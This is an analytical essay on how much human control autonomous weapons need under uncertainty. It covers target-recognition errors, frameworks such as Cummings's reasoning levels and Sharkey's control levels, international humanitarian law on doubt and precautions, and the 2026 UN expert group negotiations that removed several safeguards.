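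Armed forces have a strong incentive to let weapons continue an attack after losing contact with an operator, because jamming is an effective defence against weapons that hold fire. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation, reports that Russia uses drones and missiles that can lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after contact is lost. Finishing an attack on a target that a human has already approved carries less risk than letting the weapon choose a new one, but the weapon still cannot recognise that someone has just walked into the target area.

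### Errors that raise no doubt

All these arrangements are triggered only when the software detects its own uncertainty. If it is confident but wrong, it does not request help, so neither a quick supervisor nor a safe default can help. For example, if villagers flee a burst dam in abandoned army lorries, the software may correctly identify the vehicles as military lorries with 99.5 per cent confidence, and so not request a check on who is inside.

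Designers can add stopping rules that do not rely on confidence, and Shaya's experiments suggest one for radar. The network's training images showed 30 vehicle types from the angle used in the test, but showed another ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9 per cent of the test images of those ten types and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the other 30. Shaya calls such mistakes confident, although the published results include only label counts, not confidence scores.

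The angle of each radar image is normally known, so Shaya recommends comparing the image with the reference image closest in angle for each possible vehicle, and calling an analyst if the two differ greatly. A commander could also forbid attacks in snow if nobody had tested the software in those conditions, or stop the drone if it found far more targets than intelligence had predicted. The last rule might save the villagers, because a sudden stream of army lorries on a quiet road would trigger it. But it might also stop an attack on a real convoy, and it would not protect a family in a single lorry.

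Random checks can reveal high-confidence errors that no rule was written to catch. If the software reports 99 per cent confidence but is right only 90 per cent of the time, a review of 29 randomly chosen cases has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁹). If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is about 25 per cent, so a single mistake would be a reason to check more cases. The drone would have to hold fire on those 29 vehicles until the reviewer had finished, and she would need better evidence than the video the software had already used.

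## Does greater uncertainty call for more human control or less?

A drone that registers high confidence in a wrong assessment will not alert its supervisor, so its commander has to decide beforehand how much control people should keep. One view is that people should keep more control as a situation becomes more confusing, because rules and training data cover familiar cases and only a person can make sense of the rest. The opposite view is that they should keep less, because people in confusing situations are often rushed, frightened and badly informed. On this view, the commander should settle as much as possible in advance and rely on a thoroughly tested machine.

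### Four levels of reasoning

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has developed the first answer in detail. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) builds on a 1983 scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. Cummings adds expertise as a fourth level and argues that tasks with more uncertainty require higher levels. She considers computers the better choice for most skill-based tasks and people the better choice for tasks that require expertise.

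Keeping a drone in steady flight is a skill. The autopilot compares the drone's actual height, heading and speed with the intended ones and keeps correcting the difference. If the sensors are reliable, it does this better than a pilot, who takes about half a second to react and struggles to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

A drone can fly over a set area and take pictures by following rules. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) gives another example, the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that lands itself if it loses its communications link. Computers follow rules reliably, but designers have to provide the right ones, including what to do when cloud hides the ground.

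Knowledge is needed when no rule fits the situation. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings imagines a drone whose software labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. The mistake may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but on a strike someone has to realise that the label makes no sense in that place.

Her example of expertise comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English labeling it a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant was a biological weapons facility. Whoever approved the attack had to consider whether the plant had ever made milk, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

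The scheme is most useful for dividing a mission into tasks. The drone over the farm track can fly itself and follow its search pattern while its supervisor decides what the shape under the tarpaulin is. Stronger gusts would make the flying less certain, but that would not be a reason to give her the controls.

Cummings's framework is less useful for deciding how much uncertainty is too much, because she describes the levels as a continuum without clear thresholds and gives no unit for measuring uncertainty. Even if people are better than computers at expertise, they may still be bad at it. More than 30 years later, they still dispute whether the plant was a legitimate target. Her evidence about generative AI comes mostly from tests of GPT-4, and newer models reason much better, so the point at which people outperform machines has probably moved.

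A person may also have the right kind of judgement but no time to use it. Cummings recalls that in 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and communication delays kept its remote crew from intervening.

### What people add, and when they fail

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that a person who has time can judge a warning using knowledge the warning system lacks, such as why people start wars. The Soviet system reported five American missiles. Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning partly because nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Suppose a real first strike would appear as only five missiles one time in 100, while a fault would show so few half the time. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a fault by 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01).

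The same reasoning could have misled him. If the fault had produced 500 missiles instead of five, his knowledge of nuclear strategy would have made the false warning more convincing. The case is also famous because he was right, so it cannot show how often other officers in his position would be right.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a failure of human judgement during a firefight in Afghanistan. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

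Ramos had three sources that agreed. If each were wrong one time in five and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong less than one time in 100 (0.2³ = 0.8 per cent). But soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching may mistake any movement for the enemy. In the extreme case, where the second and third reports follow the first, all three would be wrong one time in five. Neither an experienced officer nor a computer could detect from the reports alone that the later ones had followed the first.

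Ramos nevertheless argues that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road, he writes, could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which by inferring intent from behaviour and context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in open ocean and in structured airspace. He also concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. His story is therefore a stronger argument for giving commanders better software than for trusting their judgement. The example of the child is a better argument for keeping a person involved, because a soldier who understands what the child is doing can hold fire.

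Even with a direct view of a target, people may misidentify it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cummings, *Technology and Society*, 2019) recounts how American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One crew member on the radar aircraft supporting the fighters had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

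### The case for deciding earlier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested early on that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear, anger or frustration and because engineers can program them to be more cautious about opening fire. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini summarise his argument in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. A robot can wait to see whether a figure in a doorway is armed without risking a soldier's life, and waiting is most valuable when the situation is unclear.

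Arkin saw "daunting problems", including the need for software that could distinguish targets well enough. Removing fear also does not provide missing information, since a machine without fear still cannot detect what is hidden under a tarpaulin. The benefit also depends on a commander choosing caution. Lack of fear would not have protected anyone from the drones reportedly used near Bakhmut in 2024, which had instructions to destroy everything in their area.

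Jamming, the speed of an attack or the number of systems can also rule out live control. Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at a British defence laboratory, write in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that control set in advance may then be the only feasible kind.

Cummings goes further and proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". A senior decision-maker would first certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Engineers and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets do not. She argues that if such a weapon ever met the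 standard, there would be an obligation to use it.

This conflicts less with Cummings's four levels than it seems to, because she gives people the most uncertain judgements but wants them to make those judgements before an attack, when they have time. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) repeats that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight and calls for physical test ranges instead of a general ban on AI in weapons. She would still prohibit generative AI in weapon control until engineers can predict its false outputs.

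Her evidence from self-driving cars also shows how hard certification would be. In an analysis of crashes in San Francisco, false detections of obstacles accounted for 50 per cent and unexpected actions by other people for 33 per cent. Designers had anticipated neither cause, and both emerged only when the cars drove on public roads. Certification before then could have missed the causes of 83 per cent of those crashes. Physical testing would have found some of these causes, but a test range cannot reproduce an enemy looking for new ways to fool the weapon.

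Covering even the known conditions takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than two mistakes in 100 cases, testers need 149 independent cases without a mistake. Five types of terrain, four types of weather and three levels of traffic make 60 combinations, which would require 8,940 cases in total. Someone would also have to measure how often people make mistakes in the same conditions.

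Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that machines and people fail in different ways, so a weapon that makes fewer mistakes overall may still make some that a person would easily catch. In adversarial tests, recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

This objection is convincing if the person can only refuse attacks. Suppose software wrongly accepts 2 per cent of harmless vehicles as targets and a hurried supervisor wrongly accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent and both have to agree, they will attack 0.1 per cent of harmless vehicles (0.02 × 0.05). The supervisor improves safety even though she makes this error more often than the software. If she accepts all of the software's labels, the rate remains 2 per cent. If either can order an attack without the other, it rises to 6.9 per cent (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). A test that only compares the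 software with a person would not measure the benefit of requiring both to agree.

### Schemes that match control to conditions

Several schemes are designed to let the level of human control vary between missions. An early one, ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), came from a working group led by NIST, the US standards institute, in the 2000s. It describes an unmanned system by the complexity of its mission and environment and by its independence from people. Environmental complexity includes terrain, obstacles and weather.

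ALFUS helps compare what machines can do, but a high score for independence does not mean that a machine should operate independently. It also covers unmanned systems in general, and what makes an environment difficult for a vehicle may differ from what makes an attack dangerous for civilians. For example, a smooth street full of shoppers is easy to drive along, but an attack there could endanger many people.

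*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes three kinds of control to address the unpredictability of weapons: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where people use it; and human supervision. A commander can combine these. If she cannot supervise a drone throughout its flight, she can restrict it to a smaller area or to targets that look unlike anything else there. But she still has to judge when a tighter limit makes up for weaker supervision.

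Amoroso and Tamburrini start from strong human control and allow exceptions only by international agreement. Their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapts five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the human and the machine do | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack. | Prior approval |
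| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a human chooses. | Prior approval |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it. | Prior approval |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks unless a human stops it. | Supervision with a veto |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within the goals set beforehand. | Advance limits |

L1 and L2 are the default, with exceptions that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. In their later article, Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider L4 for systems that only defend against objects such as missiles, and L3 for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. A weapon that learns, swarms or loiters would normally need L1 or L2. They rule out L5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

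The default places the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. This is sensible when nobody knows how a weapon will behave, but it could leave people undefended while governments negotiate an exception. Britain's Royal Air Force has applied a similar standard on its own initiative. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it asked for a version of the Brimstone missile that lets a person select the target with a laser, because the missile's autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

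In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), the philosopher Lisa Miracchi objects to starting from fixed levels. She would first ask what a person may permissibly not know, then choose an arrangement that keeps that person's ignorance within those bounds. For a weapon whose attacks a person can veto, the question might be which events during an attack are likely enough to require a way to stop it. This approach makes it easier to separate different kinds of uncertainty, although people may disagree about which kinds are permissible.

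None of these schemes provides a tested numerical threshold for switching from one arrangement to another. ALFUS comes closest to measurement, but its scores describe autonomy and do not specify what supervision is needed. Boardman and McNeish present six dimensions of human control, including time, understanding of the situation and ability to predict the system, and turn them into sample design requirements. One requirement is to give a trained person "sufficient time", but each project has to decide how many seconds that is.

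### The three arrangements compared

The table below brings together the ratings for prior approval, supervision with a veto and advance limits, and adds the time each needs.

| | Prior approval | Supervision with a veto | Advance limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification uncertainty | Much | A little in shared airspace, much where nearly every track is hostile | A little near look-alikes, much where there are none |
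| Context uncertainty | A moderate amount | A little | A little |
| Time-and-place uncertainty | Much | A moderate amount | Much |
| Behaviour uncertainty | A little | A little | A little |
| Unforeseen situations | A little to a moderate amount | A little | Almost none |
| Time needed during the attack | Enough to check every target. If it runs out, the weapon holds fire. | Enough to notice and stop a mistake. If it runs out, the weapon fires. | None, because people decide before launch. |

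Each column assumes conditions that suit its arrangement, such as a second source of information for approval or a small area with few civilians for advance limits. A commander needs to check that a column's assumptions hold for her mission before choosing it for its ratings.

The row for behaviour uncertainty helps explain why the two sides of the debate talk past each other. No arrangement tolerates much behaviour uncertainty, but testing and certification can reduce it before launch. They do much less to establish whether a family is in the farmhouse today, which someone has to find out near the time of the attack. Certification and human control therefore often complement each other.

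Equal amounts of uncertainty can call for different remedies. Suppose a drone proposes 100 attacks, and ten of them would go wrong because the software has mislabelled a vehicle. An approver with independent evidence might approve 90 per cent of the correct proposals and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 correct attacks and one wrong one, so the share that go wrong falls from 10 to about 1 per cent.

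Now suppose every label is correct, but in ten of the 100 cases someone will walk up to the vehicle after the last image. The approver cannot tell these cases from the other 90 and confirms 90 per cent of each group, so 10 per cent of the approved attacks still go wrong. A ban on attacks near houses might prevent nine of the ten bad attacks and also rule out 30 good ones. One of the remaining 61 attacks, or 1.6 per cent, would go wrong. More human control solves the problem of wrong labels, but a limit set before launch does more to prevent harm to people who arrive after the last image.

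### Defending a ship and hunting vehicles near a town

| | Ship in open sea, facing missiles | Drone hunting vehicles near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Little doubt if no friendly aircraft are nearby | Much doubt, because many vehicles look alike |
| Context | Few people near the target | People and traffic move constantly |
| Time and place | Time unknown, but the ship's weapons have a limited range | Time and place unknown along the whole search route |
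| Behaviour | Doubt mainly about unusual tracks | Doubt about buildings, shadows, damage and decoys |
| Unforeseen situations | Fewer, though a stray aircraft is possible | Many, such as an evacuation |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Often minutes, sometimes less |

A missile flying at 300 metres per second towards a ship will arrive 50 seconds after it appears on radar 15 kilometres away. If the system takes ten seconds to track the missile, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it and must do so five seconds before impact, the crew have 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. That may be enough to approve one interception. If four missiles arrive together and each needs separate approval, an operator has five seconds for each.

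A human veto combined with limits set in advance suits this mission. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen explains that operators of close-in ship defences such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper set minimum and maximum values for a target's speed, angle of approach and other features. The system then attacks anything within those limits, including friendly objects, so the crew should switch to approving each attack beforehand when their own aircraft are returning. The air defence inquiries also support this precaution.

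If the ship instead faces an aircraft with a crew, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to approve the attack, even on the high seas. There is often time for this because an aircraft is slower than many missiles and radar may detect it much farther away. A faulty identification would also kill people, whereas a mistaken shot at an empty drone might not.

Near the town, prior approval is the best of the three arrangements, but it may still be inadequate. On a road where one object in 100 is a target, a flag from the drone's classifier was right 32 per cent of the time. One independent check raised this to 81 per cent, which still leaves about one wrong attack in five. A second independent check of the same quality would raise it to 97.5 per cent, but a commander who considered a wrong attack 99 times as bad as a lost target would need 99 per cent. She should then hold fire or get more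 evidence, and giving the machine more freedom would make matters worse.

Time pressure can change that judgement, but only if waiting could cause real harm. Suppose a launcher will fire in five minutes, each check takes two minutes and the drone's missile flies for 20 seconds. A supervisor has time for both checks and the missile's flight if there is one launcher, because together they take four minutes and 20 seconds, but not if there are two. If the launcher is aiming at a block of flats, the commander may consider a wrong attack only three times as bad as letting it fire. The supervisor's threshold would then be 75 per cent, and one check would be enough. The attack would still endanger anyone near the launcher, so she would also have to look at its surroundings before approving it.

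A veto would be a poor compromise here. If the drone announced an attack and gave the supervisor ten seconds to object, the supervisor could not complete even one of the two-minute checks, and the drone would be as likely to fire at the pipe as at a launcher. Advance limits could work if intelligence identified a launch site well outside the town, with no houses or farm traffic nearby, and the commander restricted the drone to that site for 20 minutes. She would then need to look at the site just before launching the drone.

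## How much uncertainty do the law and current rules allow?

A commander who has restricted a drone to one launch site for 20 minutes still has to ask whether the law allows an attack despite the remaining doubts. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States, Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan have not. Customary law binds those countries to many of the same rules, though states disagree about which ones. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons or express any rule as a percentage.

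### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher normally meets this definition, unlike a load of irrigation pipe. The protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires.

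Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both are forecasts, so the rule allows for context uncertainty. Suppose the supervisor of the drone over the farm track is sure that the vehicle is a launcher, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that a family of four is close enough to be killed. On average, the attack would kill 0.4 civilians (0.1 × 4). She may approve it if that risk is not excessive, but the law does not specify how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify.

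Now suppose she is sure that nobody is nearby, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the vehicle itself is a farmer's lorry. The probability is the same, but she cannot simply weigh it against the value of a launcher, because the doubt is now about whether she may aim at the vehicle at all.

Article 57, on precautions, deals with that doubt. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The supervisor should probably order a second pass if the drone can make one safely, but she may have to decide without it if the launcher is about to fire on a town.

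### The rules on doubt

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using one for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

The second presumption clearly covers a farmhouse that might contain a command post. Whether it covers an unidentified shape under a tarpaulin is less clear, because the doubt there is about what the object is. The duty to verify matters more in that case.

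Neither presumption applies if the attacker has no doubt. An approver who trusted the outdated record of the school in Minab had no reason to apply the presumption for schools. But even a confident approver has a duty to verify, so the question for Minab would be whether the planners could feasibly have obtained newer pictures before the war.

The United Kingdom qualified these rules when it ratified the protocol in 1998. It declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The US Department of Defense moved in the other direction in 2023, when it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

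Courts judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a version of this test in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

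This test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not excuse someone who never asks how old a picture is. For an autonomous weapon, the available information includes the test results and the gaps in them. A reasonable commander who knows that nobody has tested the drone's software on snow-covered tarpaulins would probably wait for better weather or require approval for each attack, even if she cannot say how often the software will fail.

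### Does the law imply a number?

In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC said that the standard for targeting cannot be as strict as the one for criminal convictions, and must reflect the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. On that approach, a supervisor with an hour to watch a parked vehicle needs to be surer than a ship's crew with 20 seconds to decide. Stricter and looser readings of "in case of doubt" are both unattractive. Attacks would almost never be lawful if any doubt at all ruled them out, while 49 in every 100 could hit civilians if a target only had to be more likely than not to be lawful.

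The argument for setting a numerical minimum for certainty is that software needs a number, and a vague legal standard leaves an engineer to choose it. A stated minimum would at least let lawyers and commanders debate the number before the weapon is launched.

However, a numerical minimum could weaken the duty to verify, because the law regulates the effort people make to remove doubt as well as the amount of doubt left over. Suppose the minimum is 95 per cent and the drone's software is 96 per cent sure. A second pass would take two minutes and might show that the object is pipe. Under the numerical rule alone, the drone could fire at once, but Article 57 would require the second pass if it were feasible.

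Another difficulty is that mistakes add up over many attacks. If every attack has a 95 per cent chance of hitting a lawful target, a soldier who makes two attacks will probably make no mistakes (0.95² is about 0.90), but an army that makes 1,000 should expect about 50. A lawyer who examines each attack separately might find all 1,000 lawful, even though the army could predict roughly how many would be mistakes. Soldiers seldom record how sure they were, so this problem was easier to ignore before software started to produce confidence scores.

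A numerical minimum therefore makes sense as a design requirement, as long as meeting it does not replace further checking. Diplomats have shown little interest in setting one. In a debate recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC observed that the control measures under discussion set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. Singapore added that the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction.

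### Can a judgement made at launch cover a later attack?

If people set a weapon's limits in advance, the only human judgement may come six hours before it attacks. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

Several governments think an early judgement can be enough. In the same United Nations debate, the British delegate said that Article 57 concerns expected effects and anticipated advantage, and that armed forces put their judgements about these into practice through controls on the weapon and on where and how they use it. Israel's delegate said people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and activation, without continuous supervision. Singapore objected to a proposed requirement that people remain able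 to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Its example was air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no realistic chance to intervene.

The ICRC partly agrees. It told the meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which is harder when they know less about those circumstances.

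The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. If the bus had a 20 per cent chance each hour of ceasing to carry soldiers, the chance that it was still a lawful target would be 80 per cent after one hour and 26 per cent after six (0.8⁶). Because a tank's status is much less likely to change, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

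The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A person's status can change even faster than a bus's, because a soldier may be wounded or surrender moments before the weapon fires. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply to a weapon without a communications link, because the commander cannot learn that the attack should be cancelled and could not stop the weapon if she did. On one reading, the duty binds people only while they can still act, so it no longer binds an artillery crew once a shell has left the gun. That is reasonable for a shell that lands within a minute, but applying the same reading to a six-hour search would let a commander escape the duty by choosing a weapon without a link. The better view is that a long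 search without a link requires stricter precautions before launch. The judgement at launch can then cover an attack if the facts it depends on are unlikely to change before the mission ends.

### What the UN expert group removed

Governments have discussed how to put these principles into rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, set out the formulations on which the group had provisionally agreed. The text had no legal force, and its opening lines stressed that no part was final until all of it was.

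Its most important clause on uncertainty prohibited the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). States would also have to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. People in the chain of command would have to understand what the weapon could and could not do, helped by testing that included realistic simulations.

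Negotiators added the words "predictable" and "reliable" after the December text. Under the draft as of 5 June 2026, states should ensure that they can adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works.

The group adopted its final report at the end of its session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compared the published version with the June draft and found many of the draft's safeguards missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports several of the same deletions.

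| Safeguard | December 2025 text | September 2026 report | When negotiators removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Absent | Probably after 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not in those words, though people had to be able to anticipate and control the effects | Absent | Added by June, removed after 3 September |
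| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Absent | By the debate on human control early in the final session |
| Bar on the system significantly changing its mission limits without a human | Included | Absent | Probably on the last night |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Absent | By July |
| Duty not to make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law | Included | Absent | 3 September |
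| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Absent | During the closing negotiations |

The UN disarmament office's page for the meeting (UNODA, 2026) lists drafts of 5 June, 7 July and 3 September. According to a transcript of the 3 September meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, kept the disputed terms on predictability and added explanations of them. He did not list the ban on unanticipated effects among his main changes, which suggests that it was still in the text.

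The next evening, Turkey's delegate was still commenting on the clause about mission limits. The chair then suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock" while delegations finished the text. They finished in the early hours of 5 September, although the official adoption date is the 4th.

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* account of these closing negotiations, based on documents and three sources. American and Russian diplomats reportedly worked on the text behind closed doors for about 15 hours. Besides the wording on predictability and ethics, they reportedly removed a requirement for humans to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The December text contained no such requirement for each target, only a human "assessment of legal obligations", particularly regarding the effects of how the system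 identifies, selects and engages targets. Either negotiators added a stricter clause in 2026 or the newspaper's description is imprecise.

The final report keeps a human role. It requires "control and human judgment", where the December text had "human judgement and control". Supporters and opponents of the new word order both thought it mattered. Israel's delegate had argued that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control, while Portugal's delegate insisted that control must be inherently human. According to the chair, the report also still calls for people to be able to understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That preserves part of the idea behind predictability, but a drone that often confuses lorries with launchers is unsafe to use near a farm even if its operators understand that flaw.

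### Which weapons the report covers

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system: a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated".

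Sari thinks the looser wording may cover networks whose members change during an operation. One sensor might spot a vehicle, another might confirm its identity and a third machine might attack it. If so, nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination will form the weapon. This would make behaviour uncertainty worse, because engineers cannot test every combination. It also leaves states unsure which sensors and software they must review under Article 36 of the protocol, which requires them to check whether new weapons would be lawful. (The British campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this rule.)

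Before the report's adoption, the chair clarified that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. If they give the system a category and it selects which objects to attack, it still counts as autonomous. This is close to the American distinction between a particular formation of tanks and "any tank of this model". A drone sent to attack launchers along a road would therefore count as autonomous, however tightly its commander had limited the mission.

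### Why governments disagreed

The argument over the "anticipated and limited" clause was partly about whether it only repeated existing law. The United States said it duplicated another clause, which required states to use these weapons in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing obligations and had been in the draft for a long time without objection. On this point, the two countries disagreed more about whether repeating the law was useful than about the law itself.

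Israel made a more substantial objection and asked to keep only the word "limited". According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel's delegate said the law requires a reasonable effort before an attack to assess the expected harm, using the information available at the time. In Israel's view, using a weapon can be lawful even if people cannot foresee its effects, since unexpected events are common in battle.

Israel is right about the protocol's wording, because the rule on indiscriminate weapons refers to limiting effects, not to anticipating them. But an attacker must also weigh expected civilian harm against the expected advantage, and a commander who has no idea whether her drone mistakes buses for armour cannot do that properly. The deleted clause would have required her to keep the drone on the ground until she knew more. Without it, she could argue that she made a reasonable effort with poor information,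 and a critic would have to show that launching was unreasonable. The deletion may leave her legal duties unchanged, but it removes a clear statement that she must not launch when there is too much uncertainty.

The debate about predictability focused on definitions. Russia, India and Israel questioned what terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered that AI and robotics specialists already use these terms, and proposed definitions. Predictability, for example, would mean being able to reliably expect the system's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. That definition would cover snow, which is foreseeable, but not an unforeseen situation such as villagers fleeing in army lorries.

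Turkey said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The ICRC describes the July draft's requirement as "adequately predictable and reliable", which supports Pakistan's point. "Adequately" is vague, but even a vague requirement would have given military lawyers a reason to ask for test results.

Turkey was also concerned more broadly about new duties. Its delegate said the report created no legal obligations, did not require constant direct human control and would apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not want its agreement to suggest that the protocol's rules bind every state as customary law. It opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

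In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that there was no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm.

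This last claim could be true of a well-tested weapon in a suitable place. But it is a weak argument against requiring predictability, because a government that cannot predict how its weapon will behave cannot show that the weapon will reduce harm.

Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, and warned that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but sufficient for negotiations. Moon A-young of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group, told Hankyoreh 21 that after an accident, it would be harder to trace what had gone wrong without the deleted terms.

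### The November review conference

Supporters of a treaty then hoped that the convention's review conference in Geneva would open negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had backed negotiations by September. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its 128 members. But the conference decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the final days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

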